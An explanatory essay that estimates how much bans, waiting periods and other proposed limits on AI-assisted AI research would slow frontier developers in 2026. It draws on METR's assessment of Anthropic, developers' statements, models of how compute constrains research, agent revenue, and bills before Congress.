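A limit on autonomy can slow progress without changing the training of any model. Developers use agents to write code and run experiments for their next models. They also sell agents to customers, which helps pay for chips, and they can train new models on records of agents at work. A limit that interferes with any of these uses could delay later models. It could also let a competitor take the lead, in which case progress would continue elsewhere.

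### AI labour in AI research

The cost of banning AI from research depends mainly on how much of the work AI speeds up. Suppose AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Progress then runs at

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

times its old speed. A ban returns it to the old speed, which is a slowdown of *a* × (1 − 1/*s*).

If AI triples the speed of half the work, progress is 1.5 times as fast, so banning its use would slow progress by a third. If AI triples the speed of only a fifth of the work, the ban would slow progress by about 13%.

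| Share of work affected (all figures invented) | Speed-up of that share | Overall speed with AI | Slowdown from a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 3 times | 1.15 | 13% |
| Half | 3 times | 1.5 | 33% |
| Half | 100 times | 1.98 | 50% |
| Nine-tenths | 3 times | 2.5 | 60% |

Tripling the speed of nine-tenths of the work saves more time than making half of it 100 times faster. We therefore can't infer much about the speed of a company's research from AI writing most of its code unless we also know how much of the work used to be coding.

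Anthropic has said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output under every standard economic model Kwa considered, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa is a METR researcher giving a personal view, which some colleagues dispute.

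A reply to Kwa considers the case where other work is a strict bottleneck, so that every result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If a researcher used to spend half the week coding, even instant coding could at most double the number of results and the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that researchers have found ways to use code in place of other work, or that much of the extra code adds little.

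### What developers and evaluators reported in 2026

Google DeepMind gave the most sceptical account. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes the company's October report, which found no significant speed-up in the lab's progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

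Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in late November that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the lab's recent gains (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Agents control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026).

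These statements can be reconciled. If each advance takes more research than the last, progress slows unless somebody does more research, and AI labour may be keeping Google's trend steady. A ban would then slow Google down even though AI had never visibly sped it up. Still, Kavukcuoglu had a commercial interest in presenting the lab as advanced, and calling something a significant factor does not show how large its effect is.

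Anthropic's account changed over a few months. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

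Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is running at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. By the end of the month, it had said that it met it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

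The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

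METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Outsiders can't check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers speed up.

The AI Futures Project used these figures to estimate AI's own contribution in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, and 80% of that increase is about 0.7, so the estimated speed-up from AI is about 1.7 times. By the formula above, AI would have that effect if it tripled the speed of about 62% of the work.

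The next table applies the same reasoning to a ban. It takes the old rate as 1 and assumes that AI causes 80% of any speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

| Current rate | Part of the rate due to AI | Rate after a ban | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 18% |
| 1.4 | 0.32 | 1.08 | 23% |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 38% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 53% |

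A complete ban on AI in research would therefore have slowed Anthropic by roughly a fifth to a half in late 2026. The true slowdown could be somewhat larger, because researchers already had some help from AI during METR's comparison period in 2024 and 2025. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely it tracks broader ability.

A ban on only fully automated self-improvement would slow developers much less than a broader one. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, so the ban would leave today's mixture of human and AI work, and most of the present speed-up, in place. This may change soon. The blog Noahpinion describes an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar 5 to 7 days improved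 it by 23%.

OpenAI's account is more of a forecast. Pachocki wrote in November that AI could conceivably bring many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss may have causes other than AI.

### Why nobody has a better measurement

Surveys give a rough idea at best, because people are poor judges of how much AI improves their work. In May, METR (2026) asked technical workers about both speed and value, because people may use AI to do quickly what they would otherwise not have bothered to do. The workers reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value. In another document from May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey and concluded that it offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

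A controlled trial should give better evidence, but METR has had trouble running one. It pays software developers $50 an hour and has them do half their tasks without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to take part on those terms. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore misses many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so its results will tend to understate the benefit. The refusals also suggest that an AI developer's own staff would find a ban hard to accept, though they do not show that staff would be much slower without AI.

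A ban on using AI for research will probably slow progress more as time goes on. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the automation of coding by tracking the speed-up from AI minus 1 and estimating how long that quantity takes to double. If research as a whole followed this pattern, a speed-up of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after another. A ban would then slow progress by 33% at first, 50% after one doubling and 67% after two.

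### How chips limit the gain

Research needs chips as well as labour, so a lab whose researchers become three times as productive does not progress three times as fast. Suppose a lab can run 100 experiments a month, and AI raises its supply of good ideas from 100 to 400. Testing only the best 100 helps, but the lab cannot test the other 300 that month.

A simple way to model this gives labour *L* and computing power *C* equal weight:

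research speed = √(*L* × *C*).

Tripling the labour then multiplies the speed by √3, or about 1.7. That matches the AI Futures Project's estimate, though the weights are only an assumption. If chips were a strict bottleneck, extra labour would not raise the speed at all.

A ban would also free the chips that agents run on, which would partly offset the slowdown. If a lab uses 20% of its chips to run research agents, and these agents quadruple its labour, losing them would halve its speed. But the freed chips would allow 25% more experiments, raising its speed by a factor of √1.25, or about 12%. The ban would then reduce the lab's speed by 44% instead of 50%.

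It is hard to tell how tightly chips constrain research today. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. But in December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both could be right, since progress limited by a scarce resource can still speed up as the supply grows.

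The need for chips has also moderated competition, according to Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*. Developers have to wait for new generations of hardware, a delay that nobody has to enforce. If AI labour can largely replace chips, that wait will no longer slow developers down.

Training data may be another constraint. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why coding and mathematics are the easiest subjects to automate. A model can write many problems, keep those whose answers pass a check, and use them to train its successor. Models can't generate training data this way for work that is hard to check. AI research is largely programming, so a ban on self-improvement would apply to the field where self-improvement is easiest.

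### Revenue from agents

Agents already bring in a lot of money. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of the year, an annualised rate of 81 times. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. That total includes chatbots and other products, so agents earned only part of it.

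A run-time limit that made agents less useful would reduce this income, though probably not to zero. Many programmers already check in often with their coding agents and would still pay for one that had to ask permission. A business that wants an agent to work overnight would have less reason to pay.

A developer that earns less can buy fewer chips later. Suppose a developer pays for all its research chips out of revenue, and a limit cuts that revenue by 30%. If it then has 30% fewer chips the next year, its research speed under the square-root model would be √0.7, or about 84%, of what it would have been. Investors might make up the shortfall, but their funding depends on expected future sales. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that wide deployment is one of the main ways developers justify the scale of their spending. It also lists court cases, compliance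 and old computer systems among the reasons deployment is slow even without a new legal limit, so such a limit might reduce revenue by less than it appears to.

A limit on products could even speed up research in the short run. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep growing at that rate because there was not enough computing power. When chips are that scarce, a developer that had to turn customers away would free up chips for experiments, though it would have less money to buy chips later.

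### Data from users' sessions

Records of customers working with an agent could be useful for training because they contain corrections and messy tasks that nobody has written an automatic check for. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on the chats and coding sessions of individual users who allowed it. The change did not apply to business customers, whose work is probably closest to what developers most want their agents to learn.

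Developers have published little about how much they gain from such sessions. They have other sources, including synthetic problems and the work of their own engineers, who use the newest models all day. Losing customers' sessions would matter most in subjects where a developer employs few experts, such as accounting or law.

A cap on steps would leave a developer with few records of long tasks. An approval rule might improve the data, because users would judge each step when they approved or rejected it. A developer could use those judgements to train an agent that needed less approval.

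### Limits on products and use inside the company

A rule about what a company may sell does not restrict what its own staff may run. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview and its successors began in April 2026, within the period when METR estimates that progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate. We don't know how fast Anthropic would have moved without them, but they did not bring its progress down to the old pace. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for an industry slowdown while METR was still carrying out its assessment.

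Some of Anthropic's later steps affect its own work. It delayed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Constantin adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people, including several senior leaders of capability research, to safety and security work. Of these measures, the staff transfer may slow capability growth most, because researchers can use a six-week pretraining delay to find better methods for the next run and recover some of the lost time.

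Outsiders know least about internal use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could reach that judgement only because Anthropic showed it private data.

### What one company or one country can achieve

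A company that slows down alone delays the frontier only until a competitor overtakes it. Suppose company A would reach a dangerous ability in month 12, company B in month 14, and the makers of open-weight models in month 18. If A waits six weeks, the ability arrives in month 13.5. If A waits a year, it arrives in month 14, because B gets there first. A law that held both companies back for a year would delay it until month 18. To delay it further, the law would also have to bind the makers of open-weight models.

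The real gaps are about this size. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on hacking tasks. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law would not apply to their developers, though export controls on chips might slow them down.

The example treats the followers as independent, but they partly depend on the leaders. Developers train models on the answers of stronger models and copy published methods. If the leaders slow down, the followers have less to copy and may slow down too. By the same logic, keeping a model off the market could hold back competitors more than the company that built it. Neither effect appears in the measured lag.

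In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that one company can also influence others by example. Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, but admits that being in the lead also accelerates the field. A White House accord has since recommended steps like Anthropic's embedded evaluators to the whole industry. However, evaluators slow a company only slightly, so their spread is weak evidence that competitors would copy a practice that delayed them substantially.

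Amodei opposes a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. His critics cite the same danger as a reason to pause. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near a cliff and says the driver needs to stop.

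### The waiting period for new models

Of the proposals, Amodei's "speed limit" bears most directly on AI labour. It would require a developer to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may extend it.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how quickly one model leads to the next. Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so each generation is delayed by at most the length of the wait. The table uses this maximum delay and invented development times.

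| Time for a model to help produce its successor | Greatest slowdown from a 14-day wait | Greatest slowdown from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 13% | 50% |
| 14 days | 50% | 87% |
| 2 days | 88% | 98% |

At something like today's pace, a 14-day wait slows developers very little. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, developers who spend two weeks with the old one lose only about 2.3 days of progress. But if AI began producing successors every few days, the same rule would make the process several times slower, which is the situation Amodei has in mind.

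Häggström calls a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off, and six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. The value of those 12 weeks depends on how long the process would otherwise take and on what safety researchers can do with the time.

### What the other proposals would bind

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. This would in effect limit pretraining but not autonomy. A developer at the limit could still improve its models through reinforcement learning,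 practice with tools and AI-assisted research. Such a limit would not have stopped o3, which improved greatly on GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Kaplan objects that the measure is easy to game and would push developers towards reinforcement learning.

The bills in Congress differ mainly in whether they apply before a model is finished. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so it mostly concerns deployment. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies, making developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties,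 and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would have begun in June 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, the limits would start too late to affect that step.

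The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Casar, is the broadest proposal. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with listed "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Casar has since named a narrower ban on only recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Khanna's planned bill includes a similar ban and licences for training.

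None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The table shows what each would restrict.

| Proposal | Release and use of finished models | Training | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Testing and audits | Risk assessment before each run | Waiting period for new models |
| OpenAI's limits | Safeguards required at each limit | Limit on how well a model predicts text | Not directly |
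| SAFE AI Act draft | Liability, and power to block models | Possible limits on growth in capability | Only through the same limits |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Not directly | Not directly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligent and precursor systems | Pause on advanced development | The same pause |
| Casar's narrower ban | Not directly | Where models improve themselves | Ban on recursive self-improvement |
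| Khanna's planned bill | Sandbox and air-gap standards | Licences for frontier models | Ban until safeguards exist |

Limits on research are the hardest of these to enforce, because they depend on the purpose of the work. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. An agent that repairs a data pipeline, speeds up a chip's software or builds a test for safety researchers may or may not be doing that kind of research, and the code could look the same either way. A regulator would need to see what a company's agents work on each day and who assigned the work. The embedded evaluators that Amodei and the SAFE AI Act draft propose could provide some of that information, if the company did not control what they could report.
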